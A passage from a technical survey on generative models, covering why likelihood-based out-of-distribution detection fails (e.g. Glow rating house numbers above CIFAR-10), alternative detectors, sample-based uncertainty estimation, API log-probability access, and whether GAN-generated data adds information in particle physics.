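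A language model again needs an approximation to get the right distribution over whole texts. *Power-SMC* (2026) draws tokens from a proposal and corrects them with weights computed from the model's probabilities. If the proposal is the model with its logits divided by $T$, the weights for the town at $T = 1/2$ are 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after a clear morning and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 after a cloudy one. These weights restore the 78%. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers, including SMC-based ones, don't reproduce this distribution accurately for long texts with realistic amounts of computation.

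## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from their likelihood

A generative model's probabilities might help detect inputs unlike its training data. A classifier trained on photographs of animals will still label an X-ray as an animal, often with high confidence. In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested training a density model on the same data as the classifier and refusing to classify any input to which the density model assigns a low density.

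Unfamiliar inputs (also called out-of-distribution inputs) can have high density under a model trained on log-loss, so a test for low density can miss them. The argument for such a test is that training raises the density at the training examples, and because the density has to integrate to one, this lowers it elsewhere, where unfamiliar inputs lie. But this only makes the density outside the data low on the whole. It can still be high at particular points, because log-loss is an average over the data and has little influence on the density where data never fall.

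The detector also relies on a poor assumption about unfamiliar inputs. If they come from a known distribution $r$, the best possible test ranks inputs by the ratio $p(x)/r(x)$, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Ranking them by the likelihood $p(x)$ alone amounts to assuming that $r$ is equal everywhere. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal detector if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. But a picture drawn uniformly from all possible pictures looks like static, unlike the unfamiliar pictures people worry about.

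### House numbers with a higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on several kinds of explicit model, including Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and computed its log-loss on SVHN, which contains same-sized photographs of house numbers. They also trained it on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

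| Glow trained on | Test pictures | Log-loss (bits per colour value) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-colour pictures | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

The difference between 3.464 and 2.389 bits per colour value adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values. The model therefore made a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as probable as a typical new photograph of the kind it was trained on. A VAE and PixelCNN, an autoregressive image model, gave the same ranking. Averaging five separately trained Glows didn't change it, and the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues left out GANs because nobody had a good way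 to evaluate their likelihood.

These are small models from 2018, but the problem persists in later ones. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 also has a lower log-loss on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

### High density and almost no probability

Strangely, the models trained on CIFAR-10 don't generate house numbers. Part of the explanation is that average log-loss is the sum of the inputs' entropy and the KL divergence from their distribution to the model's. So inputs can have a low log-loss either because they resemble the training data or because they have low entropy. House numbers usually have smooth backgrounds, which makes them easy to predict.

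The figures in the table give a rough estimate of how likely the CIFAR-10 model is to produce a house number. The Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per colour value for SVHN pictures, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389 for the same pictures, so its KL divergence from SVHN is at least about 0.332 bits per colour value, or 1,020 bits per picture. There are at most about $2^{6319}$ typical house-number pictures, and the CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of about $2^{-7339}$. Their combined probability is therefore at most about $2^{-1020}$, so the model will never produce one in practice. It produces photographs like those in CIFAR-10 instead because there are vastly more of them, although each one is much less probable than a house-number picture.

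Nalisnick and colleagues gave a related explanation based on variance. The average colour values of the two sets are similar, but the values vary less in SVHN, which therefore "sits inside" CIFAR-10. The same effect occurs in one dimension, where a standard bell curve gives its own samples an average log-loss of 1.419 nats but gives 1.044 to samples from a curve with the same centre and half the width. Moving all the colour values in a picture towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, which supports their explanation, although their derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted type of flow.

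In high dimensions, even a perfect model can assign its highest density to a region where samples almost never fall. For example, the log-density of a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions falls by half the squared distance from the origin, and a sample's squared distance averages 1,000. The log-density at the origin is therefore about 500 nats higher than at a typical sample. But the chance that a sample's squared distance is even below 500 is less than one in $10^{41}$, because there is so little volume near the origin.

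The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, begin their explanation of the failures by noting that this set may not coincide with the region of highest density. A typicality test therefore flags any input whose log-loss is much higher or lower than the training average, so it would flag both the origin and points too far from it.

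Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, yet the typical set excludes it. If we replaced one of the 75-head sequences in the set with the all-heads sequence, the set would stay the same size and become slightly more probable.

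They are right that small size and high probability don't single out the typical set. Still, anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would reasonably suspect a different coin, because a two-headed coin always gives that sequence, while no plausible fault favours one particular mixture of heads and tails. The sequence is suspicious because of how its probability under a fair coin compares with its probability under an alternative, which is the ratio $p/r$ again.

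### Errors that log-loss hardly penalizes

Zhang and colleagues blame the fitted models. They assume that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures would never produce a house number, even with unlimited draws, so a correct model would give house numbers a probability of zero. They can't test this assumption, but they show how small an error can make unfamiliar pictures more likely than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar pictures, each with probability $10^{-6}$, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model that moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar pictures gives each of them $10^{-6}$, which is more than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ left for each familiar one. Its log-loss rises by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 unfamiliar pictures, an increase of 0.0001 nats is enough.

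By the estimate above, the CIFAR-10 model assigns even less probability to images of house numbers. Removing an error of $2^{-1020}$ would improve the expected log-loss by about $2^{-1020}$ nats, so no realistic amount of data would reveal it. A model can therefore score well on log-loss even if its density is not useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

At least part of the error is systematic, because the five Glows had nearly the same gap between the two data sets. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that a single fitted model can't be trusted on unfamiliar inputs, because many different models fit the same data equally well. Disagreement among these models would be a warning, but the Glows showed little disagreement about house numbers. Architecture also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing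 Glow's convolutional layers, which concentrate on local patterns, with fully connected ones improved detection but made the log-loss worse. They also trained PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, to give certain unfamiliar pictures a low probability, and it could do this while keeping the likelihood of familiar pictures high. These networks can therefore represent a better detector than the one ordinary training on log-loss finds.

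A more accurate density can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow as the truth, so that they knew the true density exactly, and fitted a second Glow to its samples. They measured detection by the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input is scored as more suspicious than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With celebrity faces as the unfamiliar pictures, the true density scored 0.96 and the fitted one 0.98, although the fitted model's log-loss was worse (3.67 bits against 3.45). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar result for bell curves fitted to the internal features of an image classifier, where detection improved steadily as the researchers deliberately made the fit worse.

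*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why the problem arises only with simpler pictures. For example, a model in three dimensions could be made of two bell curves, a flat patch with width 1 in two directions and $10^{-8}$ in the third, and a needle with width 1 in one direction and $10^{-8}$ in the other two. Even if the needle gets only one millionth of the probability, its centre has 100 times the density of the patch's centre, because its volume is so small. Data that vary in more directions than the training data fill a larger volume, so a model that gave them a high density would also give them a high probability, and would therefore generate them.

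Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move from a picture while staying in the region where the model concentrates its probability. In a flow, they count the directions in which a small change in the noise noticeably changes the picture. They accept an input as familiar only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high. They report that this matches or beats earlier detectors built on the same models. The method needs a model with an explicit density, but it uses the dimension to correct the judgment that the density alone would suggest.

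### The choice of coordinates

Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. If we record each tile's side, every size has the same density. If we record the area of the same tiles, a tile with a side of 0.1 has a density of 5 and one with a side of 0.9 has a density of 0.56, so the large tile looks more unusual. If we record the square root of the side instead, the densities are 0.63 and 1.90, and the small tile looks more unusual.

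Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Choose any continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, and let the true density be positive everywhere. Leave every coordinate except the last unchanged, and stretch the last one at the rate $p(x)/s(x)$. By the change-of-variables formula, the density in the new coordinates is

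$$p(x) \cdot \left(\frac{p(x)}{s(x)}\right)^{-1} = s(x).$$

The new coordinates contain the same information, but their densities rank the points in whatever order we chose. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. This also defeats typicality tests, because they depend on the density.

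Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can make a zero density positive, so an impossible input remains impossible. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. This tells us little about the true distribution of photographs, but fitted density models do assign some density everywhere, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies to the detectors used in practice.

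The coordinate argument doesn't explain the result on house numbers (SVHN), though. PixelCNN gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values of a colour, and a one-to-one relabelling of discrete outcomes leaves their probabilities unchanged. Yet PixelCNN still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. The coordinate argument shows that even a perfect density isn't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the experiments show that particular models do fail in the ordinary coordinates.

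For the same reason, the argument doesn't carry over directly to language models, which give probabilities to discrete tokens, but a weaker version does. If the town's clerk starts recording rain as "drizzle", "shower" or "downpour", each with probability 0.1, then every rainy record becomes less probable than before, although the weather hasn't changed. In Le Lan and Dinh's pixel example, nearly all the pixels are spread evenly over 1,000 shades of near-black, and about one in 1,000 is white. (The formula in their paper makes the white fraction one in a billion, but the equal densities they report require one in 1,001.) A viewer would call the white pixels anomalous, yet white is no rarer than any single dark shade. In text, the choice of tokens and the many possible wordings of one idea have a similar effect. The difference between probable and typical also applies to discrete data, as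 the coin example showed.

### Comparing with a background

A likelihood-ratio detector scores an input by $p(x)/p_{\text{bg}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{bg}}$ is a background model of pictures in general. The ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because any change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. One version trains the background model on randomly altered copies of the training data, and another on a large, varied collection of pictures.

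Correcting for input complexity is a variant of this. The score is

$$-\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the number of bits a general image compressor needs for the picture. A compressor implicitly gives a picture a probability of about $2^{-L(x)}$, so this too is a log-ratio. The correction takes away the advantage that simple pictures get from being easy to predict.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared these scores for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The figures are AUROC values, and a value below 0.5 means the score ranks the two sets in the wrong order.

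| Unfamiliar pictures | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| LSUN (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both corrections fix the failure on digits but cause new ones. For example, noise has a very high log-loss, but a compressor also needs many bits to encode it, so the two terms cancel.

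Zhang and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Whatever score a detector uses, there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than guessing. For example, moving each sample from a standard two-dimensional bell curve onto the diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the origin, produces a distribution that looks nothing like the original. But the samples' log-densities under the bell curve have the same distribution as before, so detectors based on likelihood or typicality can't detect the change. A ratio works well only if the background resembles the unfamiliar inputs that occur.

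### Diffusion models and language models

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, compared old and new detectors on twelve pairs of image sets. Besides the scores already described, they included WAIC, which penalizes inputs whose likelihood varies across several trained models, and density-of-states estimation, which checks whether several statistics of the model have an unusual combination of values. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies density-of-states estimation to a flow-matching model with three statistics: the log-likelihood, the log-density of the noise vector that the input maps back to, and the change in volume under that mapping. The table gives AUROC values, with the familiar set named first in each pair. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has different object classes.

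| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (diffusion) | 0.545 | 0.635 | 0.558 | 0.584 |
| Complexity correction (diffusion) | 0.540 | 0.625 | 0.552 | 0.576 |
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.701 |
| WAIC | 0.760 | 0.978 | 0.476 | 0.698 |
| Density of states | 0.752 | 0.911 | 0.504 | 0.693 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.992 | 0.880 | 0.838 |
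| DUO | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.876 | 0.897 |

Plain likelihood is only a little better than guessing. Its score of 0.635 with SVHN as the familiar set is surprisingly low, since Glow's likelihoods worked well in that setting in 2018. The likelihood estimates in this comparison may have been rough, and more accurate ones might do better.

The two best detectors don't use the density. DUO adds noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model, and measures how far the result is from the original. Javid and colleagues prove that this reconstruction error can also rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Suppose familiar pictures lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones lie halfway between them. With enough noise, a picture could have come from either sheet, so the best reconstruction is near the middle, where the unfamiliar pictures are. DUO therefore also measures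 how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. It needs 197 network evaluations per picture, and its settings are tuned on familiar pictures only. It still does poorly in some cases, such as an AUROC of 0.544 for celebrity faces when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set.

Other recent work keeps the likelihood but changes what it applies to. Järve and colleagues fit a diffusion model to the features of an image classifier instead of to pixels, and *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* reports that likelihood becomes effective on such features. This fits the coordinate argument, since the features were learned to tell objects apart. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) uses a diffusion model to judge pictures together with the labels that a classifier predicts for them. When trucks were left out of training,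 the classifier was occasionally confident in a wrong label, but the estimated likelihood in those cases was much lower than for confident correct labels. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) runs a flow backwards and tests whether the resulting vector looks like random noise.

For language models, the usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of a statement under the OLMo models was closely related to how often its word sequences occur in their public training data. So perplexity measures familiarity to some degree, but how well it works as a detector depends on the text. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested it with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99 for Twitter posts, 0.90 for texts about Covid and 0.65 for posts from 4chan, but 0.48 for a collection of reports.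 Its average over five kinds of text was 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the paper's own attention-based detector.

A background model can help with text too. Detectors of machine-written text often treat low perplexity as a sign of it, so they wrongly flag formal human writing, which is also predictable. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compared the perplexity with that of a second model trained on human text. With the best weighting, this raised the AUROC against *New York Times* articles from 0.838 to 0.992, but it made the detector worse at recognizing text from other generators.

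### What a GAN can offer

A GAN generator has no likelihood to threshold, but it can still help to detect unfamiliar inputs. The best-known method, AnoGAN, applies GAN inversion to the input and uses the remaining difference as the score:

$$A(x) = \min_z \|x - G(z)\|^2.$$

AnoGAN also compares the two pictures by the discriminator's internal features. A later version, f-AnoGAN, replaces the slow search with a trained encoder. *From Pixel Understanding to Semantic Insight*, a review of detection from sensor data, notes that methods like these can show where in a picture the deviation is. This is valuable in medicine. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* reports that generative models located the anomalies that had caused a liver-outlining program to fail.

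If we add Gaussian noise to the generator's output, the squared difference in this score is minus the log-density of the picture given $z$, up to scale and a constant. The full density averages over all noise vectors, while AnoGAN uses only the best one. In the town, the sampler can reproduce all four kinds of day exactly, so a kind with probability 0.06 gets the same perfect score as one with 0.54. The score therefore measures whether the generator can make an input, not how often it does. That is enough for detection if unfamiliar inputs never occur in the data, as Zhang and colleagues assume of house numbers.

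The main weakness is mode dropping. A generator that never makes hail would raise a false alarm on every day with hail, and Wu and colleagues' GANs would do the same on the digits they couldn't reproduce. Simple pictures are probably a problem too, since a plain surface is easier to approximate than a detailed photograph. In a 2018 study cited by Nalisnick and colleagues, Škvára and colleagues found that VAEs and GANs beat a plain search for the nearest training examples only when known outliers were available for choosing the settings.

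Ordinary training teaches the discriminator to distinguish real data from generated samples, which does not prepare it to detect unfamiliar inputs. At the ideal optimum, its output is 0.5 for every familiar input. For an input that neither the data nor the generator ever produces, the formula $q/(q+p)$ becomes zero divided by zero, and training does not constrain the output. For example, learning to recognize small flaws in generated images of animals does not determine the discriminator's output for an X-ray.

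One remedy is to train the generator to produce artificial outliers. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* describes an influential method that trains a GAN together with a classifier. The classifier learns to give all classes equal probability on generated pictures, which pushes the generator to produce samples near the border of the training data. How well this works on real outliers depends on whether they resemble the artificial ones.

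A classifier can learn the ratio to a background distribution from samples of familiar and background pictures, so this method doesn't require an explicit density either. The density chasm matters less here, because detection only requires ranking pictures by their ratio. The familiar pictures can come from the original data or, if those are no longer available, from a generator that covers them well.

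## Estimating uncertainty from densities and from samples

People who ask how uncertain a model is may want different things. In the town with four kinds of day, they may want the probability of one exact outcome, such as a cloudy morning followed by rain, or of an event that covers several outcomes, such as rain after any kind of morning. They may also want to know how far to trust the model's probabilities.

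Computing the probability of one exact photograph or long text requires a density. The probability of an event, such as a photograph showing rain, is easier to estimate because many different photographs can show rain, and we can count how many of the samples do.

### Counting samples

If an event has probability $p$ under the model and we draw $n$ independent samples, the share of samples in which it happens is right on average, with a standard error of

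$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The town's chance of rain is 0.3, so with 100 presses of the button the standard error is 0.046, and the estimate will usually fall between 0.21 and 0.39. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 2,100 presses. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, so 2,100 samples would give the same error for a model of photographs, provided someone can tell which photographs show rain.

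An explicit model can give a more precise estimate from the same number of draws. We can draw only the morning, read off the chance of rain after it (0.1 or 0.6), and average these chances. The variance per draw falls from 0.21 to 0.06, and the standard error with 100 draws falls from 0.046 to 0.024.

Rare events need many more samples, because the error has to be small compared with $p$ itself. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 draws, and for one in a million it takes 100 million. If the event never occurs in the sample, putting the estimate of zero into the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. We can instead ask how large $p$ could be before a sample with no occurrences became surprising. Setting

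$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So $n$ draws without the event show, with 95% confidence, only that its probability is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 days without hail, the bound is 0.3%. The sample can't distinguish a model that gives hail a chance of one in ten thousand from one that gives it one in a billion, although their log-losses on a day with hail differ by 11.5 nats.

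### Sampling where the event is common

Importance sampling can estimate a rare event with far fewer draws. It takes samples from another distribution $r$, under which the event $A$ is common, and corrects for this with weights:

$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\left[\mathbf{1}\{x\in A\}\,\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\right].$$

Suppose the afternoon temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 4. The chance that it exceeds 40 degrees is about 2.9 in ten million. If we draw instead from a bell curve of the same width centred on 40, about half the draws are above 40 degrees, and each of those gets a very small weight. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the estimate is about 7.5% of the true value. Counting days above 40 degrees would take about 600 million draws from the original curve to be as precise.

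The weights require the model's density $p(x)$, which a sample-only model doesn't provide. But if we know the density of the generator's noise, we can draw the noise from a different distribution and compute the weights from the two noise densities. The weather sampler described earlier prints a clear morning with rain when $z$ is between 0.54 and 0.60. If we draw $z$ evenly between 0.50 and 0.65, 40% of the draws print such a day. Each has a weight of 0.15, and 0.4 × 0.15 gives the correct probability of 0.06. With a deep network, it is hard to find the noise that produces the event. If we miss some of it, the estimate will be too low, and we can't detect the error from the samples.

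### The probability of an answer

A language model gives exact probabilities for texts, but its users usually care about answers. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the texts that express it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=a} p(z \mid x),$$

where $B(z)$ is the answer that the text $z$ gives. For short replies, adding up a few wordings provides a lower bound. If "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and one full sentence have probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, the model gives the answer Canberra a probability of at least 0.60.

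This doesn't work when the model reasons first. If a chain of reasoning has 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each, the whole chain has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, and a billion such chains would add up to only about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. Such a model is effectively sample-only for its answers, so we have to draw many chains and count how often each answer appears.

Nakkiran and colleagues counted answers in this way in their calibration experiments. With 50 samples per question, an answer with a true share of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The share of the largest group is also biased upwards. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, whichever appears more often in 50 samples will make up about 56% of them on average, so the model looks more confident than it is.

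Semantic entropy, a measure from Farquhar and colleagues (2024), also groups sampled answers by meaning, but it computes the entropy of all the groups' shares instead of using only the largest share. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of zero, even if no two use the same words. Seven answers of "Canberra" and three of "Sydney" have an entropy of 0.61 nats. The entropy of ten samples can't exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, so a small sample can't distinguish a model with twenty likely answers from one with thousands. Low entropy also doesn't mean the answer is true, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

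### Who gets the token probabilities

Users can use token probabilities only if the company that runs the model returns them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and found that 23% of the reachable services returned log-probabilities on request.

Access to log-probabilities differs between companies and even between models from the same company. DeepInfra, which hosts models, returns the log-probability of each generated token and of up to 20 alternatives, according to its documentation, *Log Probabilities*. OpenAI's interface also stops at 20, out of a vocabulary of more than 200,000 tokens, according to *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026). A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*,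 reports that those two models don't return log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Anthropic appears not to offer them.

A list of the 20 most likely tokens is often not enough to compute log-loss on a text the user supplies. If the token that came next isn't on the list, we know only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's. If the twentieth token's probability is 0.001, the log-loss is at least 6.9 nats, with no upper limit.

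Providers may have reasons to withhold log-probabilities. Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 log-probabilities from a single call reveal the number format a model uses internally. They found that GPT-4 uses 32-bit numbers for its logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format.

If a provider returns no probabilities, the user can only draw samples, even though the provider's model computes probabilities explicitly. The user can still estimate the probability of an event by counting how often it occurs in the samples, and can compute the two-sample Brier estimate that Shao and colleagues used for CALM.

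### How far to trust the model

Suppose one model of the town was fitted to ten cloudy days, six of them rainy, and another to 10,000 cloudy days, 6,000 of them rainy. Both give a 0.6 chance of rain after cloud, whether we read it from an exact density or estimate it from a million samples. But as an estimate of the real chance, the first model's 0.6 has a standard error of 0.155, and the second's has a standard error of 0.005. Neither a density nor samples from a single fitted model can show this difference, because it depends on how much the fitted model would change with different data.

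Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty with a posterior, a distribution over the model's parameters given the data. If we first treat every possible chance of rain as equally plausible, the ten days give a posterior with a mean of 0.583 and a standard deviation of 0.137. The forecast for a single day depends only on the mean, but a joint forecast for several days also depends on the spread. A model with a fixed 0.583 chance of rain gives ten dry cloudy days in a row a probability of 0.016%. Averaging over the posterior gives 0.28%, about 18 times as much, because the real chance of rain may well be lower than 0.583.

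Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so Bayesian neural networks learn an approximate distribution over the weights. Ensembles are simpler, since they consist of several networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. If two members give rain a chance of 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5, the same as if both had predicted 0.5, but their disagreement suggests that the data aren't enough to determine the probability. Ensembles work for sample-only models too, because we can estimate each member's probability by counting how often it produces the event.

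*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on networks that predict quantities in particle physics. Both identified noise and gaps in the training data, as did evidential regression, in which a single network predicts its own uncertainty. Ensembles are less useful when all the members make the same mistake, as the five Glows did with house numbers.

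### A posterior for sample-only models

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior plausibility of each parameter value $\theta$ by the likelihood of the data, which is the exponential of minus the total log-loss. An implicit model has no computable likelihood. Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta (2026), in *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models*, follow earlier work that replaces the log-loss with another strictly proper score $S$:

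$$\pi_S(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\,\exp\Big\{-\omega\sum_{i=1}^n S(P_\theta, y_i)\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior, $P_\theta$ is the generator's distribution and $\omega$ sets how much weight the data get. They use the energy score, estimated from samples. They cite a theorem that, under suitable conditions, this posterior concentrates on the parameter value with the best expected score. If the score is strictly proper and the model can represent the true distribution, that value is the true one.

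The width of the posterior is less reliable. For a yes-or-no event recorded as 0 or 1, the energy score is the Brier penalty. With a flat prior and $\omega = 1$, the posterior is a bell curve around the observed frequency, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For the ten cloudy days this is 0.158, very close to the actual standard error of 0.155. But for an event that happens on 1% of 10,000 days, it is 0.005, five times the actual standard error. The width also depends on the units. If the clerk records rain as 10 millimetres instead of 1, every distance grows tenfold, and the width for the ten cloudy days falls from 0.158 to 0.05. With log-loss, a change of units adds the same constant to the loss for every $\theta$, so the posterior stays the same.

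Other researchers choose $\omega$ to correct the width, but Sinha Roy and colleagues keep it at 1 in their simulations. Their main contributions are a prior that pulls most of a network's weights towards zero while leaving a few large, and an algorithm for sampling from the resulting posterior. They designed both for cases with little data and many parameters, such as their generator for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

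### Can generated data add information?

Particle physicists have argued about whether samples from a trained model can reduce uncertainty about the world. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), they compare real collisions with simulated ones, and accurate simulation takes a lot of computing time. A GAN trained on simulated events can produce more of them, often thousands of times faster. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar, 2022) argues that these extra events contain no information about the underlying physics beyond what the training events contain.

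Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantity, such as the mass of the top quark. It affects the training data, the training data affect the generator $G$, and the generator produces the new events. Once the training data are fixed, $\theta$ has no further influence. When we compare two values of $\theta$, the factors for training and generation therefore cancel:

$$\frac{P(D_{\text{new}}, G, D_{\text{train}} \mid \theta_0)}{P(D_{\text{new}}, G, D_{\text{train}} \mid \theta_1)} = \frac{P(D_{\text{train}} \mid \theta_0)}{P(D_{\text{train}} \mid \theta_1)}.$$

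The ten cloudy days described earlier favour a 60% chance of rain over a 50% chance by only 1.22 to 1. A generator trained on them might produce a million days, 600,000 of them rainy. Anyone who mistook these for real observations would rule out 50% with near certainty, but the evidence is still only 1.22 to 1. The argument isn't specific to GANs, so it also applies to normalizing flows and language models.

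Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They trained a GAN on 100 points from a curve with two peaks, divided the range into slices of equal probability, and measured how well different samples estimated the probability of each slice. A sample of 10,000 generated points was only as accurate as 150 to 500 real points, depending on the number of slices, but this was still more accurate than the 100 training points. Butter and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's tendency to fit smooth curves, which evens out random bumps in the data.

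The two results are compatible. Matchev and colleagues assume that physicists can analyse the training data in any way they like, which includes training a GAN on them. A GAN can improve on a histogram of the raw points because the histogram makes no use of smoothness, but fitting a smooth curve directly can also do this. When Butter and colleagues fitted a curve with the correct formula and five unknown numbers, it was worth 300 to nearly 1,000 real points. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) also concludes that the gain can be real while the information content stays the same.

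Matchev and colleagues accept some uses of GANs, such as replacing only a slow stage of the simulation that contributes little to the total uncertainty. *Calomplification* (2022) notes that ATLAS, one of the LHC experiments, had already built a GAN into its simulation of particle showers in the detector and planned to generate over a billion events with it. Matchev and colleagues would accept replacing the whole simulation only if physicists could put correct error bars on the generated data without knowing the true distribution, since otherwise they couldn't claim any gain in precision.

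### Forecasting the gain

Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025) try to supply those error bars in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*. They agree that any gain requires additional assumptions, and illustrate this with a bell curve whose width is known to be 1. They estimate its mean from 1,000 points and use the fitted curve to calculate the share of outcomes between 0 and 0.5, which is as accurate as counting 70,000 real points. The gain comes from knowing the curve's shape and width. If the real width were 1.1, the calculated share would be off by about 0.016, which is more than the standard error of 0.012 from counting the 1,000 points.

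An ensemble or a Bayesian network can be used to estimate a generative network's error. Suppose ten generators, each trained on 1,000 days, produce 10,000 days each, and the share of days with hail averages 5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across the generators. The variance across generators is then 0.000025. Sampling accounts for 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000, or about 0.000005, which leaves 0.00002 for differences between the models. An estimate from about 2,300 real days would have a variance of 0.00002, so the estimated gain over the 1,000 training days is a factor of 2.3. This calculation needs only samples, but it misses errors that all ten generators share.

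One test of the method used points scattered around a ring. In two dimensions, the estimated gain was about 7 with the extremes left out, and it agreed reasonably well with the true gain. In four dimensions, the estimate was 2.8, but the true gain was only 1.3. The method correctly predicted that the network would do worse than its training data in the outer tail. The network was an autoregressive model with exact densities, but this did not make it reliable for rare outcomes.

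With simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks, the result depended on what was measured. For the share of events in a high-mass range that contained about 400 of the 500,000 training events, the best of three generators had a gain slightly above 1. In a classifier test for any difference across the whole range, the best generators were only as informative as about a tenth of the training set.

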